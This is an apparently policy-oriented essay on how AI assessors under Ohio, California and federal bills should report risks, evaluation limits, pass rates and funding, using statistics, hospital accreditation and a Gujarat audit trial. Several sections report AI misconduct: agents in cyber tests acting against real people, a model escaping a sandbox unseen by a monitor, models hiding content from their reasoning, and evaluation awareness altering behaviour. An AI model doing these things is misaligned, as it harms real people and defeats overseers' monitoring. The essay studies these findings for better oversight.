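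A legislator can't tell how strong a model's safeguards are from how capable it is. AISI compared the two across a group of models and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. If anyone can download a model, users can easily remove its safeguards, so its capability score alone is close to a full measure of the risk.

### Observed and potential risks

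Ohio's bill asks for both observed and potential risks and benefits to society. An observed risk has already occurred in real use, for example when criminals use a model to commit fraud. An assessor infers a potential risk from what a model can do. Many of an assessor's most important findings fall between the two, because the assessor has seen the model do something dangerous, but only in a test. Our assessor should put these findings under their own heading. If it listed the score of 78 as an observed risk, readers might think someone had made a weapon.

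In cybersecurity, the evidence for AI's benefits and the evidence for its risks can differ widely. In November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The extra repairs were therefore an observed benefit of AI, while the rise in attacks was still a potential risk. A report that merged the two into "AI is transforming cybersecurity" would be accurate but too vague to help anyone set a budget.

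Studying real use can also make a potential risk look smaller. AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions in conversation. It also found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up believing no more misinformation than people who searched the internet, though it noted conflicting results from other studies. An annual report that gave only the first finding would have alarmed legislators more than the evidence justified.

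An IVO would struggle to observe most harm to society because it examines models and rarely meets the people they affect. AISI surveyed more than 2,000 people to learn how many use AI for emotional support, but a private assessor with five clients probably wouldn't pay for such a survey. Its best source would be the incident reports that Ohio's bill expects it to demand from developers, and those reports cover only what developers notice. An assessor that has observed no harm should therefore explain where it looked.

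### Risks outside the assessor's licence

In the summer of 2026, AISI tested the cyber skills of AI agents, giving them internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. OpenAI wrote that two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most of the tests around the start of October.

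An Ohio IVO licensed to check only for cyber risk might have no method for judging whether agents stay within their instructions. It would still have to describe the problem in its annual report, without naming the developer, and judge whether existing protections were adequate. Virginia's original bill was narrower, covering only significant risks that the assessor had observed during its assessments and not the protections against them.

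Virginia's limit would keep out speculation that a cautious assessor might include to protect itself. However, it could also exclude a danger that the assessor had good reason to expect but had not yet seen. Ohio's wording is better on balance, provided the assessor separates what it saw from what it suspects.

A useful entry would give the total number of runs, the number in which the problem occurred, and the conditions, such as whether the agents had internet access. The assessor should admit that it has no tested method for this risk and name an office or expert group that could investigate. It should also state that its approval of a product doesn't cover the problem. Otherwise a customer who reads about the danger and then sees the product on the list of verified models could assume that the assessor had dealt with it.

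### When a yearly figure is out of date

In the December 2025 report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster trend.

An assessor on a yearly schedule would have a worse problem. Suppose it tests a model in January and files its report 15 months later, in April of the following year. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will have grown about ninefold by then (2 to the power of 15/4.7). Legislators would receive a report giving the limit as 16 minutes of expert work when the best models could handle nearly two and a half hours.

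AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. An annual report covering only released products would miss these risks.

Urgent findings call for a faster notice than an annual report. AISI told OpenAI about the runaway agents on 3 August, nine days after the test began. Bodies that publish yearly reports already alert the public between editions. The NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November 2026 and issued a further warning four weeks later, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The International AI Safety Report, an expert review with advisers from 30 countries, also has updates between its main editions, such as its *Second Key Update* (2025).

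Ohio's bill would require an IVO to notify the attorney general in writing of any material change to its own methods, but it sets no similar duty for a dangerous finding. The attorney general could partly close this gap through licensing, because every applicant must explain how it will coordinate with the authorities. A licence could depend on a promise to report certain events, such as a model passing a danger threshold, within days. The IVO should repeat the test first, since a false alarm could seriously harm a company, and should tell the developer and the attorney general before the public. The annual report would then record when the IVO sent each notice and what happened next.

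Trend lines help show slower changes. A legislator learns little about what to expect next year from a single score of 78, but four years of scores on the same test would at least show whether 78 was a sudden jump. An assessor that changes its test should run some older models on the new one so that scores can be compared across years. It should also date each result by the release date of the version it tested. AISI plotted models by their original release dates even where it had tested later versions, and it acknowledges that this may make progress look slower than it was.

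A trend is still a weak basis for prediction. The next two models broke AISI's trend, even though the 4.7-month figure had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn. The two models also came close to the limit of what the test could measure. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When a model does this, the assessor can report that its limit lies beyond the longest task, but needs harder tasks to find out where.

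## Reporting whether evaluation methods and resources are adequate

When an assessor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be safe, or the assessor may not have looked hard enough. For example, an assessor that spent at most an hour trying to break each model's safeguards would have succeeded against the model that AISI broke in about ten minutes, but given a clean result to the one that took more than seven hours. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the British government's announcement of AISI's findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so a time limit that is generous one year may be far too short the next.

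Under Ohio's bill, each IVO would report whether existing evaluation resources are adequate. A yes or no alone would be of little use to legislators, who need to know how much work went into the year's results and what that work could have missed.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose our hypothetical assessor tests whether models secretly sabotage the work they are given. It runs the test 25 times on each of its 12 models and sees no sabotage. (The two models it refused failed other tests.) How often could one of these models still sabotage its work?

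If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The assessor finds the rate at which that chance is 5%, because a model with any higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of trials. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), called the 95% upper bound. It is roughly 3/*n* unless *n* is very small.

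**How much a run of clean trials rules out**

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model shows no failures in 25 trials, the assessor can say only that its failure rate is probably below about 11%. A model that sabotaged one task in ten would still have about a 7% chance of showing no failures.

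A failure rate estimated by combining trials of several models applies to each model only if they all fail at the same rate. Suppose an assessor tests 12 models 25 times each and all 300 trials are clean, which suggests a failure rate below 1%. If 11 of the models never sabotage anything and the twelfth does so 10% of the time, there is still a 7% chance that all 300 trials are clean. The assessor would then report a rate below 1% for a model whose actual rate is 10%.

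The mistake is easy to miss because the average failure rate of those 12 models is indeed below 1%. But the low failure rates of the other 11 don't help a bank that has installed the twelfth. There is also little reason to expect models that five companies trained in different ways to fail at the same rate.

To get every model below 1%, the assessor would need about 300 trials for each, or 3,600 in all, 12 times as many as it ran. If it lacks the resources for that, it should publish the 11% and explain what a better figure would require. The item on evaluation resources should reveal this kind of shortage.

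The 11% bound may be too low, because it assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 25 trials are five scenarios repeated five times each, and a model always makes the same choice in a given scenario. Then the assessor has only five independent observations, and the bound is 45%. The report should therefore give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

Some failures are too rare for this kind of testing to find. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass all 25 trials about 98% of the time, but it would fail about 1,000 times a day if customers gave it a million daily tasks.

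### When a model suspects a test

The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. This is doubtful for models with evaluation awareness, which AISI describes as recognising an evaluation and changing behaviour as a result. For such a model, the 11% bound applies only to how often it misbehaves when it may think it is being tested.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no attempts, but found that models could tell tests from real use, which makes the result less reassuring.

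The problem has grown since then. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports on pre-release tests of models. It focuses on monitors, often AI models themselves, that read an AI agent's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop it before it does harm. AISI had warned in May, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that such oversight could degrade. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

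The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, describes the main experiments:

- AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems worth about six minutes.
- AISI told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The experiment doesn't show how often models do this without instructions.
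- AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

The 45% comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. Both figures are useful, because 45% measures what the model can do when it tries and 16% measures how often the instruction led to an unnoticed escape. An annual report that gave either figure without saying which runs it counted would mislead people.

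In one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model can consider that possibility, dismiss it and behave as it otherwise would, so the figure doesn't show how often its behavior changed.

Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring how test awareness affects behaviour. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave an investigator tools for reading a model's internal activity and had it review the transcripts of its behavioural audits. A judge then scored how strongly the readings tied test awareness to what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

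cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, in either direction or size. This is a fair complaint. If awareness made the model more careful, the audits make it look safer than it is. If the model behaved worse because it thought nothing was real, they make it look more dangerous.

Models sometimes behave badly because they think they are in a simulation, or at least give that as their reason. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the July incident in which agents in AISI's cyber tests acted against real people. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore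 recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

I think a failure in a suspected test should count almost in full, and a clean run should count for less.

Test runs without failures are weaker evidence the more often the model suspects a test. Suppose the assessor runs a model 300 times without a failure, but the model raises the possibility of a test in 96% of the runs. It showed no suspicion in only 12 runs, and 12 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for all 300.

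That count is pessimistic, because many of the other 288 runs probably do reflect the model's normal behaviour. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so it may have suspected one in some of the 12 runs too. The 96% also comes from one test of one model, and an assessor would have to measure the rate in its own tests.

Our assessor could report that no model sabotaged the task in 25 runs, which puts each model's failure rate in tests below about 11%. It could also say that it has no reliable figure for real use. It should add how often the models mentioned being tested and what the assessor did to make the tests realistic. AISI, for instance, built a tool that simulates the environments in which companies use models. If the assessor runs each scenario in a more realistic and a less realistic version, it can also report whether the models behaved differently.

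### What to disclose about the work

The table below shows how our assessor could describe a year's effort.

**Invented figures: the effort behind one year's results**

| Item | What the public could see | What could go to the regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Public interface only: 5 models. Also a version without safeguards: 4. All of this plus internal records and staff: 3 | The access given for each named model |
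| Time allowed | 4 to 20 working days per model | The dates and days for each developer |
| Computing budget | $600,000 for all tests | Spending on each model |
| Specialist staff | Cybersecurity: 5. Biology: 1 | Names and qualifications |
| Tests that models now max out | 7 of 30 | Each model's scores |
| Requests refused | 9 of 60 requests for access | What the assessor asked for and why the developer refused |

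Most of the public column describes the assessor, so developers have little reason to call it a trade secret. A legislator who remembers that one developer's model scored 78 on the biology test can see that one biologist is too few for 12 models. Naming the seven tests that models have maxed out would usually be harmless too, and would show where the assessor won't be able to tell whether next year's models are more dangerous than this year's.

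The computing budget needs more protection, because the amount of computing a test uses could help a rival estimate what an unreleased model costs to run. Anthropic's June framework lists cost and size among the details that evaluators should keep confidential. A total for all 12 models reveals much less. The wording of a refused request can also be sensitive, because a request for the records of a particular experiment reveals that the experiment took place.

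A developer may not want the public to know that it refused a request, but embarrassment alone doesn't make the refusal a trade secret. Refusals also affect what the annual report can cover. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not give AISI the model for testing before its release, although similar American organisations got access. If an annual report left the model out, readers might not realise it was missing.

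The totals are most useful when the assessor links them to its conclusions. Our assessor approved nine models. If four of those approvals were based only on access through the public interface, the assessor should say so in the report, because readers can't tell that from the access totals in the table.

METR (2026) linked its conclusion to its access and evidence in its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR disclosed that it had worked under an unpaid agreement, with API access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and said this judgment rested mainly on one benchmark task, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It also gave the date of its observations and directed readers to its later study, which drew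 on much more internal information. Readers can therefore tell how much weight to give the conclusion.

Ohio's bill and California's signed law both require a summary of methods, which is a natural place for these details. The summary should cover the kinds of tests, the number of scenarios and runs, the scoring rules and what counted as a failure. It shouldn't include the test questions, since developers could train their models on them and make next year's results worthless. The regulator could hold a full set of the questions and check that the assessor used it.

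### Grading the depth of an audit

A regulator could ask for a single grade instead of a list. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At level 4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

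The recommended baseline for all frontier AI is level 1, and the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers is level 2. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

The scale would stop people from reading every approval as the same kind of assurance. But it would do little to distinguish between good audits now, because current practice reaches level 1 at most. Five models tested through a public interface and three tested with internal records might all receive the same grade, or no grade. An annual report should therefore give the access figures alongside the grade, at least until some audits reach level 2.

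*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do, because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. Our assessor could apply this by reporting how many of its nine approvals were still valid on the day it filed. If developers had substantially changed four of the models since approval, it would report five.

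Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI or promote assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, and would gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. It is a weaker reason to be cautious about the scale, because the scale makes the limits of their own work easier to see.

### A legal duty to state the limits

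The most explicit duty to report such limits is in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill by Representative Obernolte, who co-wrote the federal discussion draft. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

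The IVO would have to describe "any material limitation on scope, access, or information" in its report. It would also state the period covered, the materials it reviewed, its methods, and anything that kept it from assessing the developer's safety framework thoroughly. A senior member of the IVO would sign a statement that the report omits no material information, and that statement would be false if the report left out an important refusal by the developer. A developer that did not provide the required access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

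The bill's list of definitions doesn't include "material", so an assessor that wanted to keep a client could decide that a refused interview was immaterial. A count of every refused request, material or not, would leave less room for this.

Each of these reports would also cover only one developer. The department would send Congress a combined report on safety incidents every year, but nobody would have to combine the limitations that assessors report. If six assessors each reported that they had too little time, Congress might never learn that the problem was widespread.

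### The objection that the field isn't ready

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" also asked in their letter for certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct, owe a duty of confidentiality and work to clear standards.

The objection has some force against annual reports. Without common standards, one IVO may call its resources adequate when another with the same resources would not. An assessor without expertise in biology may not know which biology tests it should have run.

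A regulator needs reports of shortages before it can fix them. An assessor can count the days it had, the specialists it employed and the requests that developers refused, even without an agreed standard. A missing biologist at one IVO is a licensing problem for the regulator, but if no IVO has one, the field has too few biologists and the legislature could pay to train more. Anthropic's framework calls for government or pooled funding for evaluators, and legislators would need figures like these to decide how much to spend and on what.

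The *FRONTIER Act* would allow for the shortage by giving developers a year to hire an assessor after the department first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others from entering the market. The office could describe the whole market better than any one IVO, but it would probably still depend on the IVOs to learn which tests had stopped working.

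Under both the federal bill and Ohio's, an IVO that admits its methods are obsolete could lose its licence. The federal bill partly protects an IVO that has reported a developer's failings and recommended adequate corrections, but it has no similar protection for one that reports its own failings. A law could let the regulator give an IVO a fixed period, perhaps six months, to replace an obsolete test, but only if the IVO had reported the problem itself.

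## Reporting verification results, and why they depend on who pays

Our hypothetical assessor could truthfully publish a pass rate of 50%, 75% or 82% for the same year's work. It verified six of its 12 models outright (50%) and another three with conditions, for a total of nine (75%). If it leaves out the model whose developer withdrew, it verified nine of 11 (82%). Ohio's bill calls for aggregated results but doesn't define a pass rate, so each IVO could pick the figure that suited it.

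### Four results and several pass rates

A regulator could prevent this by requiring every IVO to use the same four results as our assessor (verified, verified with conditions, refused and withdrawn), publish the count for each, and state the denominator of any percentage it calculates from them.

**Pass rates from the invented example**

| Rate | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 of 12 models | Models approved outright |
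| 75% | 9 of 12 models | Models approved, with or without conditions |
| 82% | 9 of 11 models | Completed examinations that ended in approval |
| 40% | 2 of 5 developers | Developers whose models all gained approval |
| 80% | 4 of 5 developers | Developers with at least one approved model |

The 82% figure is probably too high because it excludes the withdrawn model. Had that model been assessed, the approval rate would have been ten of 12 (83%) if it passed and nine of 12 (75%) if it failed. A developer that expects to pass has little reason to withdraw, so 75% is the better guess.

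Second attempts cause another problem. Suppose developer D fixes its refused model and the assessor approves it a month later. The assessor could then report approving ten of twelve models, though only nine passed on the first attempt. Both figures are useful, because the first-attempt rate describes what developers submit and the final rate describes what reaches customers.

American hospital accreditation shows how much these choices matter. Private accreditors inspect most hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. A hospital that passes counts as meeting Medicare's safety rules, much as a verified AI model would gain legal protection in Ohio. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, oversees the accreditors.

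CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) tabulates each accreditor's surveys (inspections), denials and withdrawals for fiscal year 2021. The Joint Commission, by far the largest hospital accreditor, made 913 hospital surveys and denied accreditation four times (0.4%). DNV, a smaller rival, made 167 and denied it 13 times (8%). Some of this roughly 18-fold difference may reflect the mix of surveys rather than strictness. An accreditor must deny any hospital with a serious deficiency on its initial survey, and initial surveys made up a quarter of DNV's work but only 4% of the Joint Commission's. If every denial came from an initial survey, which the table doesn't show, the denial rates for initial surveys would be 31% for DNV and 11% for the Joint Commission. DNV would still look stricter, but by a factor of less than three.

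Assessors can also raise the pass rate by recording a problem as less serious than it is. CMS found that accreditors sometimes did this with deficiencies, and warned that it could make the number of denials falsely low. If our assessor changed its two refusals to approvals with conditions, its pass rate would rise from 75% to 92% without any model becoming safer. A regulator could guard against this by listing the problems that always require a refusal.

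### What the developer gets to choose

Under a voluntary scheme, a developer may choose who assesses it, which models to submit and whether to let the assessor finish, and each of these choices can raise the pass rate.

Suppose a model should be refused, but each assessor has a 20% chance of approving it by mistake. If the developer can try three assessors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If two refuse and one approves, the refusals might be counted anonymously in the totals of two other annual reports, and nobody would connect them with the approval. An assessor should therefore ask every applicant about earlier refusals by other assessors and applications withdrawn from them, and report how many of its approvals followed either.

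A developer can also submit only its safest models. If our five developers offered 20 models between them, the assessor would have approved nine, and customers could be using the other 11, which it had refused, never finished examining or never seen. The assessor could count these from the developers' public product lists.

The total number of withdrawals does not show why developers withdrew. A developer may have cancelled the product for commercial reasons, or it may have just learned that the assessor had found something serious. The report should therefore include the stage at which each examination stopped and whether the assessor had already told the developer about a problem that would have led to refusal.

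### Checking the results by repeating the work

A regulator can test an assessor's results by having somebody else repeat some of the assessments. CMS did this with accredited hospitals for decades. State inspectors did their own full survey within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then looked for serious deficiencies that the state recorded but the accreditor missed.

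The disparity rate is the share of repeat surveys in which the accreditor missed at least one serious deficiency. For hospitals it was 42% in the 2019 fiscal year (42 of 99) and 45% in 2020 (18 of 40). There is no rate for 2021 because CMS stopped the surveys in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and did none the following year. CMS published these as its latest figures in September 2025, more than five years after the last survey, and an AI regulator with the same delay would be describing models that hardly anyone still used.

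The denominator matters here too. In 51 of the 99 hospitals surveyed in 2019, the state found no serious deficiencies, so there were none for the accreditor to miss. In the other 48, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency at 42, or 88%. Agencies that provide care at home had a disparity rate of only 8% that year because the state found serious deficiencies at just eight of the 84 it surveyed. Accreditors missed at least one at seven of those eight, again 88%.

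These figures probably make the accreditors look somewhat worse than they were, partly because a hospital can deteriorate in 60 days. The calculation also gives no partial credit, so the Joint Commission had a 100% disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals in 2020 even though it had made some findings comparable to the state's in all five surveys. CMS won't calculate a rate from fewer than five surveys, but five is still very few. Even for the 40 hospital surveys in 2020, the range of two standard errors either side of the rate is about 29% to 61%.

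CMS warns that small samples may produce higher disparity rates. Its example halves the number of surveys but keeps the number of misses at 12, which doubles the rate. In practice, halving the number of surveys would also roughly halve the number of misses. A small sample makes the rate less certain, so it could come out too high or too low.

Small numbers would be a worse problem for AI. Suppose our assessor wrongly approved three of its nine models and the regulator repeated two of the nine assessments at random. The regulator would have a 42% chance of picking two sound approvals and finding nothing wrong. With four repeats, the chance would still be 12%. A regulator with so few models should instead repeat a random selection of the tests on every approved model. It should also check some refusals, because the disparity rate counts only missed problems and an assessor could score perfectly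 by refusing everyone.

An AI model is easier to recheck than a hospital in one respect, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the version that the assessor tested. If the regulator tested that copy and got a different result, the cause wouldn't be a change in the model. It could still be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently each time, and the regulator would need enough runs to tell whether it was.

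CMS is now moving towards watching accreditors at work. In a pilot, observers accompanied accreditors' teams 30 times in 2019 and scored their skill and knowledge. According to CMS (2026), a rule issued in June requires direct observation, and an accreditor with unacceptable scores must submit a publicly reported correction plan. Observation can show why an inspector misses things, which a repeat survey can't. But inspectors who know they are being scored are likely to be more careful than usual, so observation is a poor substitute for unannounced repeat surveys.

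### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Hospital accreditors may miss problems because they lack skill or time, so an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence about the effect of money. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial, conducted with the state's pollution regulator, that covered 473 industrial plants.

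Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

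The researchers left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

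The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system, which let them measure how false the ordinary reports were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% did in the repeat readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported a pass rate of roughly 85% when the true figure was about 56%.

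With the four changes, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

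The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These were the plants likely to be penalized if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

The trial also gives reason to worry about which plants stay out of audits. Each year, around 30% of the plants submitted no report, although the penalty could be closure. Some said they were exempt, and some had shut down. Among plants that submitted reports, the effect on pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided reporting. Such avoidance is likely to be worse in a voluntary scheme if it happens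 even when reporting is compulsory.

### Would it work with five developers and three assessors?

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market for outside audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. But they limit their findings to the reform they tested, and AI differs from Gujarat's factories in several important ways.

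The most obvious difference is the number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial. If a state had only three qualified AI assessors, and one had sold advice to developer A while another had a former executive of A on its board, only the third could fairly assess A, so the assignment could not be random. With so few assessors, each would also expect to deal with every developer again soon, and might go easy on a company that could later offer it other work.

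An auditor with few clients also depends more on each one. A Gujarat audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, so a team with a full load earned about 7% of its fees from each plant. Our assessor would earn a third of its fees from developer A if it charged the same for every model.

On the other hand, assessors may have more reason to be honest in a market with few of them. Duflo and colleagues write that reputation tends to matter more in concentrated markets, but that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without oversight. They are referring partly to the financial crisis, when a few large credit rating agencies, paid by the companies whose products they rated, proved unreliable.

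Auditors also need time to get to know a client. An auditor needed about a day per visit at a Gujarat plant, but an AI assessor may need weeks to understand a developer's internal records. The researchers suggest longer assignments in complex settings like this. A three-year term that the developer couldn't end early would preserve most of the benefit, because the developer couldn't drop the assessor for reporting something unwelcome.

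Central payment carries over best to AI auditing because it doesn't need a large pool of assessors, only a fund that developers pay into and a public body that sets the fee. Repeat testing carries over well for anything with a numerical score. Judgements about whether a company's safety case is convincing are harder to repeat, since two competent assessors may honestly disagree. For the same reason, a bonus for matching the second opinion could encourage assessors to give overly cautious judgements.

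The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues expected higher pay alone to do little, since auditors could keep the extra money or pass it back to the client. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest of the four changes would have no evidence that it works.

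The greatest difference may be what happens after an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant. Under Ohio's bill, a developer that fails verification would lose the chance of legal protection but could still sell its model. More truthful assessments there would help customers and legislators, but they might not make the developer change much.

### What to disclose about money and control

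When the developer pays the assessor, readers need to know how much the assessor depends on that developer's money. The table below assumes that our assessor charges $500,000 per model and that developer A also buys advice on how to prepare for an assessment.

**Invented figures: where the assessor's income came from**

| Client | Assessment fees | Preparation advice | Share of fees | Share of all income |
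|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | 33% | 47% |
| B | $1.5 million | None | 25% | 20% |
| C | $1.0 million | None | 17% | 13% |
| D | $1.0 million | None | 17% | 13% |
| E | $0.5 million | None | 8% | 7% |

Readers of a report that gave only assessment fees would think the assessor gets a third of its income from A, when the true share is nearly half. The assessor refused one model each from D and E, which together provide a fifth of its income, and none from A. Two refusals are far too few to prove favouritism, but they would give a regulator good reason to repeat A's assessments first.

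Annual reports should list an assessor's other services separately because they can lead the assessor to judge its own advice. Hospital accreditors have sold such services, including mock surveys with written reports of what the hospital should fix. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) describes the concern that an accreditor could earn money by helping a hospital pass the accreditor's own inspection. Some accreditors replied that they keep the two businesses separate, but CMS doubted that this was enough.

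CMS had proposed to ban such consulting before a hospital's first survey, in the 12 months before a repeat survey, and in response to a complaint. The final rule limits the consulting and takes effect in June 2027. It also keeps an accreditor's owners, surveyors and other employees away from surveys of any facility in which they or their immediate family have an interest. An AI assessor could exclude people on the same grounds and report how many it excluded from each assessment.

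The report should name any of the assessor's directors who work for a client, own part of one or have recently left one. CMS proposed to look back two years for such ties, which seems a sensible minimum in an industry where people change jobs often. Non-profit assessors should also list their large donors. Any assessor should disclose free computing or other valuable help from a developer, because even an assessor that takes no fees can depend on a company for things it can't easily get elsewhere.

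The public version could give each client's share of income without names, although readers may guess who the largest client is.

### Two ways of policing independence

California's SB 813 regulates the contract between a developer and the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses it. The IVO may accept payment from the developer "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor any part of its amount may depend on the result. The IVO must also be independent of the developer in its operations and management.

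The ban on payment by result is worth having, but it leaves the main pressure on auditors, which is that a developer can pay a flat fee this year, dislike the result and hire someone else next year. The reference to market rates should stop a developer from hiding a bribe in an inflated fee, but it sets no minimum, and in Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for a proper audit. When clients mainly want a pass, competition drives the price towards the cost of issuing one.

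California's annual report adds little on this point, because an IVO must describe only *changes* in its governance policies and funding that affect its independence. If developer A had always supplied 47% of our assessor's income, the assessor would have no change to report. An earlier version of the bill would have asked for more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) records that the bill's author agreed to rules requiring the organisations to report on their directors and donors and be open about their income from certification. The committee had been sceptical of the bill's original plan for each organisation to check its own independence.

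Under the federal FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would instead report yearly on the whole market. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the report would also cover IVOs' independence from the AI industry and recommend ways to preserve it.

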